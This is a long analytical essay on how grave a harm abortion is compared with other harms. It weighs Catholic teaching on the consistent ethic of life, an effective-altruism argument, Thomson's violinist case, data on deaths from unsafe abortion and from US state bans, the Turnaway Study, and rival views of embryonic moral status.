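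The bishops may soon state their position more fully. In November 2026 they voted to begin updating their pastoral plan on abortion and related issues (Catholic World Report, *U.S. bishops' pro-life committee chair vows to oppose 2027 abortion expansion efforts*, 2026). Peter Jesserer Smith, in *U.S. bishops address AI, young adults, pro-life priorities and immigration* (2026), describes this as an overhaul of their pro-life priorities. The vote did not settle the content of the revised plan. In the existing *Pastoral Plan for Pro-Life Activities*, the bishops argue that a focus on abortion fits with a "consistent ethic of life", which also covers war and poverty, because such an ethic gives each issue its proper place without treating them all as equal.

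### A secular case for donors

Miller addresses effective altruists, who try to find where a given amount of money or time will do the most good. They usually judge a problem by its scale, how neglected it is, and its tractability (how much of it extra effort could solve). Miller thinks abortion scores highly on all three.

To measure scale, Miller uses a cautious minimum of 30 million abortions a year. An abortion also comes near the start of a life, so preventing one preserves almost all of that life, much as preventing an infant's death does. Miller concludes that anyone who gives money to reduce infant deaths should give abortion similar priority.

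The argument from neglect applies mainly outside the United States. Miller finds little organised effort against abortion there compared with the effort on climate change, HIV or poverty. The first million dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the thousandth million, because the first donors can fund the best opportunities. Miller thinks opponents of abortion have neglected universities, technology companies and international development organisations even in the United States.

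On tractability, Miller points out that even a small percentage reduction would prevent many abortions. Britain has more than 200,000 abortions a year, so a lasting reduction of 1 percent would mean 2,000 fewer each year. A reduction of 1 percent worldwide would mean at least 300,000 fewer, if Miller's minimum is right. Miller expects legal restrictions to achieve much larger reductions, but also recommends measures that many supporters of abortion rights could accept, such as financial support for mothers, flexible working hours and action against people who pressure women into abortions.

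These measures let Miller appeal to people who think abortion should be legal. If a fetus has even partial moral status, it is good to reduce the number of abortions without coercion. Miller compares this to animal welfare, since people can care about animals without giving them full moral status.

How much a donor should pay to prevent abortions depends on the moral weight of an abortion. Suppose a campaign would prevent 2,000 abortions, and another charity can save a child's life for $5,000.

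| Weight of one abortion, compared with a child's death | Equivalent number of children saved | Most the campaign could cost and still match the other charity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | $10 million |
| 0.1 | 200 | $1 million |
| 0.01 | 20 | $100,000 |
| 0 | 0 | $0 |

The table leaves out the effects on women, which could raise or lower the figures in every row. Miller argues that restrictions do women much less harm than critics suppose, but supporters of abortion rights reject this claim. Even without that dispute, the table shows that partial moral status can be enough to justify a campaign only if the campaign is cheap enough, and Miller does not estimate what it costs to prevent one abortion.

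Neglect is also a weaker argument for a political cause than for fighting a disease. No opposing side responds to spending on malaria, so each additional mosquito net does some good. If opponents of abortion start spending money in a new country, supporters of abortion rights may spend more in response, and the two efforts could partly cancel out. The money's effect therefore has to be judged after the other side has responded. The risk of such a response weakens the case for fighting over laws more than the case for helping mothers who want to continue their pregnancies.

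### Objections and replies

Readers raised several objections in the discussion of Miller's essay. One reader accused Miller of counting all abortions to show the scale of the problem but using only late abortions to show that a fetus matters morally. The critic noted that only about 1 percent of American abortions take place after 21 weeks, and that a fetus may not be conscious until about 30 weeks.

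Miller replied that the main argument covers abortions at every stage, and that the one about late abortions is separate and meant for readers who care only about consciousness. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the number of abortions that count still depends on the reader's view. People who think an embryo already has a morally important future can count all 30 million. Those who require consciousness can count only about 3 million if they accept Miller's disputed view that it is likely after 13 weeks, and almost none if it begins at 30 weeks.

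The same critic argued that animal welfare should come first. People kill about 70 billion chickens a year, many of them after great suffering. At 30 million abortions a year, each abortion would have to count for more than 2,300 chickens for the totals to be equal. A reader who sided with Miller accepted that the best animal charities do far more good per dollar, but answered that they also outperform charities that save children from malaria, and few people conclude from this that saving children is unimportant. This reply is effective against donors who already support children's health, but donors who have used the same calculation to decide to give everything to animal charities get no reason from it to change.

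Another reader suggested that family planning charities might prevent more abortions while giving women more control over their lives. Miller doubted this because easier access to contraception can lead some people to take more risks. He asked for a randomised trial that measured pregnancies or, preferably, abortions. Someone in the discussion cited a trial in Malawi in which a family planning programme reportedly reduced pregnancies by about 40 percent.

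That result is encouraging, but it does not show that abortions fell by 40 percent. If the women in the programme mostly postponed pregnancies they would have continued, the number of abortions might hardly change. Abortions are also hard to count where they are mostly illegal, since women have good reason not to report them. Miller suggested counting hospital admissions for incomplete abortions as a rough measure. Miller was right to ask for this evidence, but the same standard should apply to the talks and personal conversations that Miller recommends for preventing abortions. A listener who changes their mind after a talk may never face the decision, or may face it years later and choose an abortion anyway.

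## The case for treating abortion as one grave harm among several

The bishops who objected to the word "preeminent" in 2019 agreed with the majority that abortion gravely wrongs the unborn, but they refused to put it ahead of every other harm. Their position owes much to Cardinal Joseph Bernardin, archbishop of Chicago, who had just become chairman of the US bishops' pro-life committee when he gave the lecture *A Consistent Ethic of Life* (1983) at Fordham University that December. The bishops had published a letter on nuclear war earlier that year, and Bernardin argued that it belonged together with their opposition to abortion.

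### What Bernardin linked, and how tightly

Bernardin argued that the Catholic rule against intentionally killing innocent people forbids both abortion and the deliberate bombing of cities, even in retaliation. He thought the rule could not survive if people applied it in one case and dropped it in the other, and he noticed that his opponents did this. Some accepted the rule for abortion but told the bishops to stay out of national security, while others welcomed it in the debate on nuclear strategy but called abortion a private choice.

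His links to other issues were looser.

| Issue | Bernardin's link to abortion | What he concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing of cities | The same rule against intending the death of innocent people | It is always wrong |
| Death penalty | Its use does not encourage respect for life | The state should not use it, though he did not deny its traditional right to do so |
| Hunger, homelessness, unemployment | Those who demand legal protection before birth take on duties after it | Government must help the people affected |

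Bernardin called these issues "distinct problems, enormously complicated, and deserving individual treatment". In a 1984 lecture at St. Louis University, also published as *A Consistent Ethic of Life*, he denied that the ethic equates taking a life with failing to promote human dignity. The Catholic broadcaster EWTN introduces that lecture by complaining that people often use his phrase, and its nickname "seamless garment", in ways he did not mean.

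The weakest part of Bernardin's Fordham lecture is the causal claim that success on any one of these issues requires concern for society's general respect for life. He gave no evidence for this, and some history counts against it. France legalised abortion in 1975 and abolished the death penalty in 1981, and the abolition did not lead the country to restrict abortion. The argument from the shared rule does not depend on the causal claim, because a rule can apply to two acts whether or not opposition to one encourages opposition to the other.

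### Francis on lives that are "equally sacred"

Pope Francis wrote the most quoted statement of this position in *Gaudete et Exsultate* (2018), a letter on holiness. He said that the defence of the unborn must be "clear, firm and passionate", but that the lives of the poor, the abandoned, the infirm and the victims of trafficking are "equally sacred". This passage, in paragraph 101, comes just after the criticism of single-issue Christians that Cupich wanted in the 2019 letter.

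Francis was comparing lives, not acts or policies. If a destitute man's life is as sacred as an embryo's, it does not follow that neglecting him is as wrong as killing him, or that his needs should come first in a budget. But in the next paragraph Francis did address priorities, objecting to Catholics who treat the situation of migrants as secondary to "grave" bioethical questions. He said this view was understandable from a politician looking for votes, but not from a Christian.

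One commentator quoted by Catholic Online stressed that Francis was writing about holiness, not public policy. That is a fair warning against treating the letter as a voting guide, but it is less convincing for the passage on migrants, since governments decide who may enter a country. Francis gave no method for choosing between a bill that helps migrants and one that restricts abortion, but he clearly rejected the view that helping migrants can always wait.

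### Leo XIV on who counts as pro-life

In September 2025, a reporter asked Pope Leo XIV, who had succeeded Francis that year, about Cardinal Cupich's plan to honour Dick Durbin, a senator who supports abortion rights, for his work on immigration. According to Crux's *Pope weighs in on Durbin controversy hours before senator declines award* (2025), Leo replied that someone who opposes abortion but favours the death penalty is "not really pro-life". He was less sure about someone who opposes abortion but accepts the inhuman treatment of immigrants, saying "I don't know if that's pro-life."

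The Catholic Herald took this as a defence of the seamless garment. Leo asked for consistency, but he did not compare the size of the harms. Someone who opposes abortion, executions and the mistreatment of immigrants would pass his test even if they gave all their time and money to preventing abortions.

In his 2026 speeches, he discussed abortion alongside other issues but gave the right to life a special role. In January he spoke to diplomats about migrants, prison conditions, war and abortion (Exaudi, 2026). In the same address, he called protection of the right to life the "indispensable foundation of every other human right" (quoted in The Dialog, 2026).

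In one paragraph of his June speech to the Spanish parliament, Pope Leo asked whether a community that neglects the unborn, the elderly and the sick can be fully just, and called the defence of life "neither a partisan issue nor a confessional interest" (Holy See Press Office, *Apostolic Journey of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Spain*, 2026). He then spent four paragraphs on migration, naming the climate crisis among its causes, and several more on peace. The number of paragraphs is a poor measure of importance, but the speech suggests that Leo does not think abortion should crowd out other subjects.

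At an audience in September, Pope Leo quoted a passage from *Gaudium et Spes*, a 1965 document of the Second Vatican Council, that sorts wrongs into groups. Abortion appears with homicide and genocide among acts opposed to life itself, while deportations and degrading working conditions appear among offences against dignity. The council condemned them all as shameful. Ertelt (2026) emphasised the first group in *Pope Leo Condemns Abortion and Euthanasia as Acts “Against Life Itself”*, an article for the anti-abortion site LifeNews. The groups differ in kind, but the council did not present them as an order for tackling the problems.

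Leo has continued to speak about both abortion and the death penalty. In October he called the death penalty "inadmissible", according to OSV News' *Pope Leo declares death penalty ‘inadmissible’ attack on dignity of human person* (2026). In Uruguay in November he said that the unborn "already belong to the human family" and that protecting them must go together with support for mothers, fathers and families, as San Martin reported in *Pope Leo challenges secular Uruguay on abortion, euthanasia and suicide* (2026).

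In April, Pope Leo said there were "much greater and more important issues" than sexual ones, and he named justice and freedom among them. He was answering a question about blessings for same-sex couples, according to the USCCB's *Pope condemns killings in Iran, speaks on migration, same-sex blessings* (2026). The remark is not evidence that he ranks abortion low, because Catholic teaching opposes abortion as the taking of a life rather than as a sexual issue.

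### McElroy's argument, step by step

McElroy made the most direct case against a ranking. At the bishops' 2019 meeting, he called the word "preeminent" at least "discordant" with Pope Francis's teaching. He offered the bishops a choice between deleting the word and printing the pope's whole paragraph beside it, according to Catholic World Report's *Bishop McElroy* (2020).

Two bishops who met Francis soon afterwards disputed this. Naumann said that Francis was puzzled by the quarrel and agreed that abortion was the preeminent issue. Archbishop Robert Carlson of St. Louis remembered Francis calling it "a preeminent issue" and naming transgender questions as another. Their recollections differ slightly, but they weaken the claim that the bishops' wording contradicted the pope. It would have been consistent for Francis to think abortion the gravest issue in the United States and still object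 to Catholics who cared about nothing else.

In his San Diego speech three months later, McElroy listed ten goals of Catholic teaching for the coming election, including legal protection for the unborn, action on climate change and nuclear disarmament. He then asked whether abortion or climate change should come first and gave four reasons for choosing neither.

He began by arguing that no universal Catholic teaching gives either issue categorical priority. This counts against the claim that the Church requires all Catholics everywhere to put abortion first. It does not refute Chaput's narrower claim, because a priority based on American circumstances does not depend on a universal rule.

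McElroy then claimed that climate change has the larger death toll, while granting that the toll from abortion is more immediate. Even if he was right about the numbers, a larger toll would be a reason to put climate change first, not to leave the two unranked. The comparison supports his conclusion only if the immediacy of abortion's toll roughly offsets the size of climate change's, and he did not try to show that.

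McElroy next argued that abortion and climate change are both "core life issues". Some Catholics distinguish problems that kill people from those that merely make life worse, and put the environment in the second group. McElroy replied that heat, famine and conflict kill people, and that air pollution from fossil fuels already does. If that is true, climate change belongs in the first group, whatever its exact death toll.

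Finally, he predicted that partisans would "inevitably" turn any official ranking into an instruction to vote for one party. That may be a good reason for bishops not to publish a ranking, but it doesn't make the ranking false, since people can misuse true statements. Politicians who vote for legal abortion can also misuse a refusal to rank, by pointing to a good record on the other nine goals.

### From an issue to a vote

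McElroy also argued that voters choose a person, not an issue, so they should ask what a candidate will have the chance to do in office, whether the candidate is competent, and how the candidate's character will affect public life. He called prudence the "primary mode" of conscience, though some Catholics treat such prudential judgments as a second-class form of moral reasoning. To illustrate why an act's being intrinsically evil is a poor guide to how grave it is, he said that abandoning the Paris climate agreement does far more moral harm than providing contraceptives in federal clinics, although Catholic teaching counts only contraception as intrinsically evil.

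Joseph Capizzi, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, agreed that character matters and that Catholics should not set the Church's social teachings against one another. But he told Catholic World Report that voters must also consider their own relationship to a wrong, and may not cooperate in someone else's intrinsic evil, however grave or slight. His objection holds for formal cooperation, but it is weaker against a vote cast for other, proportionate reasons, because deciding which reasons are proportionate requires the prudence McElroy was defending.

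The question about opportunity has become more important since McElroy spoke. American states have been free to ban abortion since 2022, so a state legislator can now affect the number of abortions far more than before. A mayor may have almost no power over the number of abortions but a great deal over shelters for homeless people. A voter who thinks abortion is the worst harm could reasonably give it the most weight when electing a state legislator and very little when electing a mayor.

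### Mercury and the unborn

American evangelicals had a similar dispute about pollution. In 2011 and 2012 the Evangelical Environmental Network campaigned for federal limits on mercury from coal-fired power plants as a way to protect the unborn. Mercury from the air collects in fish in a toxic form. A pregnant woman who eats the fish can pass it to the fetus, where it can harm the developing brain. The campaigners said one in six American babies was born with harmful levels of mercury, and asked Christians who opposed abortion to oppose this harm as well.

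The Cornwall Alliance, an evangelical group that opposes much environmental regulation, answered with a joint statement in 2012. It disputed the scale of the danger and argued that "pro-life" should refer to matters of actual life and death, whereas mercury rarely kills a fetus and no power company intends to harm one. The group also feared that using the term more broadly would divide voters who opposed abortion.

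The objection about severity is largely right about mercury, since a child with a slightly impaired brain has lost much less than a child who has died. But it does not apply to the whole regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency expected the rule to prevent up to 11,000 premature deaths a year, mainly because equipment that removes mercury also removes soot. Most of those deaths would have been among people already born, so by focusing on the unborn, the campaign left out most of the lives the rule was expected to save.

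The objection about intention matches the Catholic bishops' distinction between direct attacks and unintended harms, but it doesn't show that a government should care less about preventing unintended harms. A legislator who votes for weak limits on mercury usually intends no one's death, and the same can be true of one who votes to keep abortion legal. Opponents of abortion can answer that the second legislator does something worse, because the law then denies one group the protection against deliberate killing that it gives everyone else. This is a serious point about justice, but it depends on the fetus having the same claim to protection as other people. It also doesn't settle how many deaths from pollution a government may accept while it tries to change abortion law.

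### Does the position treat unlike harms as equal?

DeSanctis (2019), writing in the Catholic magazine *America*, objects that many Catholic voters treat abortion as one social issue among many, and she cites the bishops' warning against "moral equivalence". Defenders of the consistent ethic answer that victims can have equal dignity even if the wrongs done to them are not equally grave or urgent. A woman who dies in a flood has the same dignity as a murdered woman, but only the murder calls for a trial. This is a good answer to the charge that Bernardin or Francis considers all these issues the same.

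It does not answer DeSanctis's argument, because she accepts equal dignity too. If issues can differ in urgency even though all people have equal dignity, abortion could be the most urgent issue. She also appeals to the number of abortions, and equal dignity strengthens that appeal because it means each of those deaths counts in full. To resist her conclusion, defenders of the ethic need evidence that another harm is comparably large, or that a particular vote or donation would do more good elsewhere.

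DeSanctis also quotes John Paul II, who wrote in 1988 that defending rights to health, home or work is "false and illusory" without the utmost defence of the right to life. McElroy argued the same way about the climate, calling the survival of the planet "the prerequisite for all human life". The argument does not show that either issue should come first. People need air more urgently than food, but a relief agency in a famine sends food, because that is what people lack and what the agency can supply.

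*Unwanted Paradigm*, an early attack on the ethic in Crisis Magazine, makes a more political complaint in its subtitle, that the seamless garment "helps liberalism, not Catholicism". Bernardin's lecture contains an answer in principle. He insisted on legal protection for the unborn, so a politician who quotes him on poverty while supporting legal abortion is as inconsistent as one who opposes abortion and cuts food aid. Only evidence about voters' behaviour could show whether the ethic has in practice made it easier for Catholics to overlook abortion.

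These replies support refusing to set one order of priorities for every country, office and election, but not refusing to rank at all, because anyone with a single vote or a limited budget has to put something first.

A sympathetic critic in the Catholic magazine Commonweal points out that, among Bernardin's issues, only abortion involves the life of an embryo or fetus inside another person. The critic also notes that the Fordham lecture mentions abortion ten times without using the word "woman" or "women". The welfare and health care Bernardin called for would help many mothers after a birth, but they would not address the burdens of pregnancy and birth for a woman who does not want them, which no public programme can take on for her.

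## The case that the harm lies in denying abortion

Many supporters of abortion rights start with the pregnant woman, whom Bernardin left out. They think that ending a pregnancy, at least an early one, does no great harm to anyone, so disease, poverty and climate change deserve attention first. They also count it as a large-scale harm that laws, costs and a shortage of clinics force women to stay pregnant.

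One way to defend this is to argue that an early embryo has no interests. According to this argument, nothing can go well or badly for a being that has never felt or wanted anything, and an early embryo has no brain to feel or want with. If so, abortion could harm the fetus only in the few cases late enough for it to be conscious. Whether moral status depends on having interests is disputed.

The other defence grants that the embryo is a person with full moral status and argues that a woman may end the pregnancy anyway.

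### Thomson's violinist

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson set out this second defence in *A Defense of Abortion* (1971). Her target was an argument with three premises:

1. The fetus is a person from conception.
2. Every person has a right to life.
3. A person's right to life outweighs a woman's right to decide what happens in and to her body.

It follows that abortion is impermissible. Most critics attack the first premise. Thomson accepted it for the sake of argument and attacked the third.

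Judith Jarvis Thomson asks the reader to imagine waking up in hospital attached to an unconscious violinist. He has a fatal kidney disease, and only the reader has the right blood type to help. A society of music lovers has therefore kidnapped the reader and connected the two circulatory systems, so that the reader's kidneys can clean the violinist's blood. Disconnecting him now would kill him, but in nine months he will have recovered.

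The violinist is a person, so he has a right to life. If that right outweighs anyone's right to decide what happens to their body, the reader must stay attached to him. Thomson expected readers to find this conclusion outrageous, and anyone who agrees with her has to give up the third premise.

She argues that a right to life is a right not to be killed unjustly, and does not include a right to everything one needs to live. Disconnecting the violinist is not unjust, because the reader never gave him a right to use their kidneys. Opponents of abortion therefore have to show not only that the fetus is a person, but also that the woman has given it a right to use her body or owes it that use for some other reason.

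Thomson did not conclude that every abortion is acceptable. If the violinist needed only an hour, she thought, refusing him would be indecent, even though he would have no right to the help. She said much the same of a woman who wants an abortion in the seventh month just to avoid postponing a trip abroad. She also denied that the right to end a pregnancy includes a right to have the child killed if it survives.

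### Responsibility, parenthood and killing

The reader in Thomson's story is a kidnap victim, whereas most pregnant women chose to have sex. Miller argues that the woman is therefore usually responsible both for the child's need and for its dependence on her. Thomson had anticipated this objection and imagined seeds that drift through the air and grow into people if they take root in a carpet. A householder fits the best screens available, but one is defective and a seed gets in. Thomson thought the seed had no right to stay, even though the householder could have lived with bare floors.

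That story suggests that taking a risk is not the same as consenting to the result. But a careful driver who injures a pedestrian did not consent to the accident either, and still owes the pedestrian help. The philosopher David Boonin replied in his own *A Defense of Abortion* (2003) that the driver made the pedestrian worse off, while the woman did not make the embryo worse off, because it has needed her for as long as it has existed. But parents do not make a newborn worse off by creating it either, and most people think they still owe it care.

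The objection from responsibility does not cover pregnancies from rape. Miller accepts this and adds that such cases are a tiny share of abortions.

A second objection does cover them, if biological parenthood is enough to create duties. It holds that the fetus, unlike the violinist, is the woman's own child. Thomson answered that parents acquire special duties by accepting them, for instance by taking a baby home, and not by biology alone. Child support is a difficult case for her view, because courts make fathers pay it whether or not they accepted the child. But American law does not make a father give his child a kidney, so even an undisputed parent's duties seem to exclude some uses of the body.

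Opponents of abortion reply with the case of a woman snowed in with a baby that can live only on her breast milk. Most people think she has a duty to feed it, and so to use her body for another person. Supporters of abortion rights can agree and still deny that the duty extends to nine months of pregnancy followed by labour. The dispute is then about how much a parent owes, which the violinist case does not settle.

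The third objection is that disconnecting the violinist lets him die of his disease, while abortion kills a healthy fetus. Kate Greasley, a legal scholar who supports abortion rights, has argued that abortion is most plausibly killing. The method may matter, because an abortion with pills is closer to disconnecting than surgery is. The first drug blocks a hormone that maintains the lining of the womb, and the second makes the womb expel the embryo. But putting a baby out in the snow is also killing, even though the cold causes the death.

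Thomson's argument does not depend on the distinction between killing and letting die, because she was willing to say that the reader kills the violinist, but not unjustly. Still, readers who thought they were merely letting him die may be less sure that disconnecting him is permissible once they see it as killing. They would find it even harder to approve if they could get free only by cutting him apart.

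### Permissible acts with bad outcomes

Suppose Thomson is right and the reader disconnects. The violinist still dies, and his death is as bad as anyone else's. If thousands of violinists died like this each year, people could reasonably want more dialysis machines without wanting to force anyone to stay attached.

Thomson's argument limits what others may do to prevent abortions, but it does not reduce any loss an abortion causes. Imagine a contraception programme that prevents 1,000 unwanted pregnancies, 400 of which would have ended in abortion. If embryos have no interests, the benefit is that 1,000 women avoid a pregnancy they did not want. If embryos are persons, the programme also prevents 400 deaths, which could make it one of the best uses of the money. A ban that stops 400 abortions would then prevent 400 deaths too, but by making 400 women give the embryos help that, on Thomson's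 view, they do not owe.

Donors who admire people for giving a kidney to a stranger already think this way. They consider the donation very good but not obligatory.

Anyone who wants to give abortion zero priority as a harm therefore has to deny that the embryo loses anything that matters, at least in most cases. Thomson herself did not believe that an early embryo is a person, any more than an acorn is an oak tree. Her followers can combine her argument with that belief, but then the belief is what justifies the zero priority.

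### How many women die from unsafe abortion

Even if abortion itself belongs at the bottom of the list of harms, whether denying it belongs near the top depends partly on what happens to women who cannot get a safe abortion.

WHO calls an abortion unsafe if the person performing it lacks the necessary skills or the setting doesn't meet minimal medical standards. By that definition, about 45 percent of abortions worldwide were unsafe in 2010–14, the latest years with an estimate. Safe abortions kill fewer than one woman in 100,000. Where unsafe abortion is common, the death rate is above 200 in 100,000. Our World in Data's *Estimates suggest that 45% of abortions globally are unsafe* puts it at about 500 in 100,000 in western and middle Africa.

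Estimates of the worldwide death toll differ widely.

| Source | Share of maternal deaths | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Guttmacher Institute | At least 8% | At least 22,800 |
| Our World in Data | About 8% | 23,000 |
| WHO brief, 2019 | 4.7% to 13.2% | About 13,500 to 38,000, if 287,000 women die of maternal causes |
| UN report on WHO's abortion guidelines | Not given | Around 39,000 |

The 2019 range comes from WHO's *Preventing unsafe abortion* (2019), and the highest figure comes from UN News' *WHO issues new guidelines on abortion to help deliver lifesaving care*. *Global and regional causes of maternal deaths 2009–20*, a WHO analysis by Cresswell, Alexander and colleagues (2025), provides the best recent evidence. It attributes 8 percent of maternal deaths to abortion, with an 80 percent uncertainty interval of 7 to 11 percent. There were 3.8 million maternal deaths in those 12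 years, which implies about 25,000 deaths from abortion a year, with a range of 22,000 to 35,000.

The true uncertainty is larger, because the researchers had causes of death for only 3.7 percent of those women. They had no data for many African countries, so the estimates there come entirely from the model. Families and doctors may also hide an illegal abortion by recording another cause of death, which makes the count too low. But the article's single figure for abortion deaths includes miscarriages, which makes it too high as a count of deaths from induced abortion.

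### Miller's challenge to the figures

*Maternal Mortality from Induced Abortion in Malawi* (Miller, 2021) traces the common claim that abortion causes 6 to 18 percent of maternal deaths in Malawi. The studies behind the upper figure dated from 1989 and 1990. A larger study of 312 deaths in 2001 found 6 percent, and one from 2007 found three deaths out of 43, or 7 percent. Malawi has 1,150 to 2,100 maternal deaths a year, so these percentages imply roughly 70 to 150 deaths from abortion and miscarriage combined.

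The paper also identified a serious error by Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, which had endorsed a claim that 12,000 women a year die from unsafe abortion in Malawi. That is more than five times the highest recent estimate of maternal deaths there from all causes.

Miller's evidence disproves the inflated claims about Malawi, but it does not show that the usual global estimate is far too high. The lower figure of 6 or 7 percent is close to WHO's worldwide 8 percent, and it is uncertain. Three deaths out of 43 are compatible with a true share anywhere from under 2 percent to about 19 percent. Both studies also drew on hospitals, so they could not include women who died at home, and a woman hiding an illegal abortion has a reason to avoid a hospital.

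Miller also argues that legalisation does little to prevent these deaths, since abortion accounts for about the same share of maternal deaths in rich regions, where it is mostly legal, as in poor ones. But the same share can mean very different risks, since 8 percent of 10 deaths is less than one, while 8 percent of 500 is 40. Miller attributes that difference to better hospitals, not to the law, and recommends spending on emergency care for pregnant women. That would help many more women than just those who have abortions, because haemorrhage kills over three times as many women worldwide as abortion does. This is a good reason to fund hospitals first in a country like Malawi, but not to keep abortion illegal.

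Official sources therefore support an estimate of around 25,000 deaths of women a year linked to abortion, probably including some from miscarriage. They don't support a precise number for induced abortion alone.

### The Turnaway Study

Most women who cannot get an abortion survive, so the case against denial also depends on how their lives go afterward. Comparing women who had abortions with women who gave birth is a poor test, because many of those who gave birth wanted a child. Diana Greene Foster and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, made a better comparison by using clinics' limits on how late in pregnancy they perform abortions.

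Between 2008 and 2010, researchers recruited women seeking abortions at 30 clinics in 21 states. One group arrived up to three weeks past the clinic's limit and did not get the abortion they wanted. A second group arrived within the last two weeks before the limit and got one. A third had abortions in the first three months of pregnancy, which let the researchers check whether women who came late were unusual. They interviewed 956 women at the start and tried to reach them every six months for five years.

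A week later, women whom the clinics turned away were more anxious and had lower self-esteem than women who had abortions, but within about a year the groups were similar on both measures. Women who gave birth after a denial were also more likely to be poor six months later, and differences in employment and public assistance lasted for years. After five years, 27 percent of them described their health as fair or poor, compared with about 21 percent of those who had abortions near the limit.

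Sarah Miller, Laura Wherry and Foster then matched participants to credit records. Being denied an abortion raised overdue debt by 78 percent, and records of bankruptcies, evictions and similar events by 81 percent. The groups' finances had followed similar paths before the pregnancy, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to existing differences between women who arrived late and those who did not.

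Critics such as David Reardon, who opposes abortion, point out that only 37.5 percent of eligible women agreed to take part and that many later dropped out. Women who felt worst about their abortions may have been the most likely to refuse. That is a serious problem for any claim about how women in general feel after an abortion. It is less of a problem for the comparison between women who got abortions and women who did not, unless the two groups refused for different reasons. Credit records help with the dropouts because they still cover women who stopped answering the phone, but they don't cover women who never joined.

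The study has another limit, which has mattered more since 2022. Its participants sought abortions near a clinic's time limit, and the researchers left out women who wanted one because of their own health or a fetal abnormality. The results may not apply to a woman who can't get an abortion at seven weeks because of a state ban, or to one with a dangerous complication.

The mental health results partly support Calum Miller's argument that abortion brings no psychological benefit over continuing an unwanted pregnancy, but not his further claim that it is associated with worse mental health. A survey after five years also cannot measure everything that supporters of abortion rights object to. They see forced pregnancy as like kidnapping, which seriously wrongs even a victim who comes home healthy and solvent. The bishops similarly argue that a direct killing is worse than its consequences alone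 would suggest.

### Births and deaths in American states with bans

State bans have since made denial far more common in parts of the United States. Two studies that Suzanne Bell, Alison Gemmill and colleagues published in 2025 found about 22,000 more births and 478 more infant deaths in 14 states than earlier trends predicted, according to *Prof. Alison Gemmill discusses her recent study*, from CCPR, a population research centre in Los Angeles. HealthDay's *States That Adopted Abortion Bans Have Higher Infant Mortality* reports that infant mortality was 6.26 per 1,000 births instead of the expected 5.93. AJMC's *Post-Dobbs Abortion Bans Raised Birth Rates and Strained Food Aid Program* (2026) reports about 14,500 extra births in 13 states in 2023 alone.

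Infant deaths from congenital abnormalities rose by 11 percent, and other infant deaths by about 4 percent. *State Abortion Restrictions and Infant Mortality in the United States* (2026), which uses data up to 2024, found a similar pattern. Deaths rose in the first four weeks of life but showed no consistent change after that. Its main estimate is 0.28 extra deaths per 1,000 births, though a second method gave less than half that.

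Some of the babies with fatal abnormalities would otherwise have been aborted, so someone who gives a fetus full moral status will not count all 478 infant deaths as additional, and will weigh them against the 22,000 births. Someone who thinks the embryo had no interests will count every infant death, along with what the parents went through, and will see the births mainly as pregnancies that women did not want to continue.

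The evidence on women's deaths is much weaker. Abraha, Buzas and colleagues (2026), in *US Abortion Bans and Pregnancy-Associated Mortality*, examined deaths from any cause during pregnancy or in the year after it. They estimated 5.1 more per 100,000 births in states with bans, with an interval from 7.9 fewer to 18.2 more. Bell, Franks and colleagues (2026), in *Abortion Bans and Maternal, Pregnancy-Related, and Pregnancy-Associated Mortality in 14 US States*, put the excess at 68 deaths, with an interval from 13 fewer to 147 more. Neither study detected a rise in maternal deaths, defined as deaths from pregnancy-related causes during pregnancy or up to six weeks afterwards.

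*New Research Finds State-Level Abortion Restrictions Associated with Increased Maternal Deaths* (Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine, 2026) describes a study that found higher maternal death rates in states with more abortion restrictions between 2005 and 2023. But Abraha and colleagues show that most states with bans already had higher rates before the bans began, with 83 deaths per 100,000 births compared with 54 elsewhere. Anyone comparing states can easily mistake that earlier gap for an effect of the law.

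Continuing a pregnancy is more dangerous than ending it. *Pregnancy- and Abortion-Related Mortality in the US, 2018-2021* (Steenland, Mercon and colleagues, 2026) reports 17 deaths from 3.7 million abortions, and a death rate 44 to 70 times higher for pregnancies that continued. Yet both risks are small. At the paper's rates of 21 to 32 deaths per 100,000 births, 22,000 extra births would lead to about five to seven more deaths, too few for either study of the bans to detect. A toll as high as 68 would need another cause, such as doctors delaying treatment for women with complications.

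In the United States, the case that denying abortion is a large-scale harm has to rest mainly on the thousands of women who go through pregnancy and birth against their will, and on how much weight that deserves. Too few women die from being denied an abortion for the deaths to make it a large-scale harm.

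## The dispute over the moral status of the unborn

Few women in the United States die for lack of an abortion, so abortion's place in a ranking of harms there depends mostly on what the embryo or fetus loses. Philosophers have given five main answers. Some hold that every human being has full moral status from conception. Don Marquis argued that killing a fetus is wrong because the fetus has a valuable future to lose. Others think moral status requires the ability to feel, some think it requires self-awareness, and others think it grows during pregnancy.

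Most academic philosophers accept early abortion. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 82 percent of the 1,125 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards the view that a first-trimester abortion in ordinary circumstances is permissible, and 13 percent took the opposite view. Only 23 percent of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so the exact share is uncertain. In a separate survey of 824 bioethicists, 87 percent called abortion ethically permissible. The PhilPapers question didn't measure views on moral status, since anyone who agrees with Thomson can answer "permissible" and still believe that the embryo is a person.

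### A human being from the first day

Robert George, a legal philosopher at Princeton, and the philosophers Patrick Lee and Christopher Tollefsen defend full status from conception. Their argument has two premises:

1. A human embryo is a whole, living human being at an early stage of life.
2. Every human being has full moral status because of the kind of being it is, whatever it can do at the moment.

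Lee and George (2006) defend the biological premise in *The First Fourteen Days of Human Life* by describing how the cells of an early embryo work together. On day 3 or 4 after fertilisation, the cells press closely together. They then separate into an inner group, which later forms the body, and an outer group, which forms the placenta. On day 5 or 6, the embryo breaks out of the membrane that surrounded the egg, and its outer cells release an enzyme that opens a place for it in the lining of the womb. Lee and George argue that a mere cluster of cells would not go through these steps in a regular order. A sperm or an egg is different because it is part of someone else's body, so contraception that prevents fertilisation kills no one.

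The moral premise is harder to defend. *Embryonic human persons* (2009) argues that an embryo, a fetus and an infant differ in maturity but not in kind. Like an embryo, a newborn cannot reason yet but will come to do so through its own growth. On this view, both newborns and adults with profound cognitive disabilities have the same status as everyone else, without a special exception.

Critics ask why belonging to a kind should matter when an individual lacks everything that makes the kind special. Some babies are born without most of the brain and will never be conscious. George and his colleagues have to say that such a baby has full status. Many people would agree that nobody may kill it, but it is less clear that its death is as great a loss as another child's. Defenders answer that if status depended on present abilities, a clever adult would have more of it than a slow one. That is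 a strong reply to anyone who grades people by ability, but it doesn't work against someone who thinks that any being with a minimal mental life has full status.

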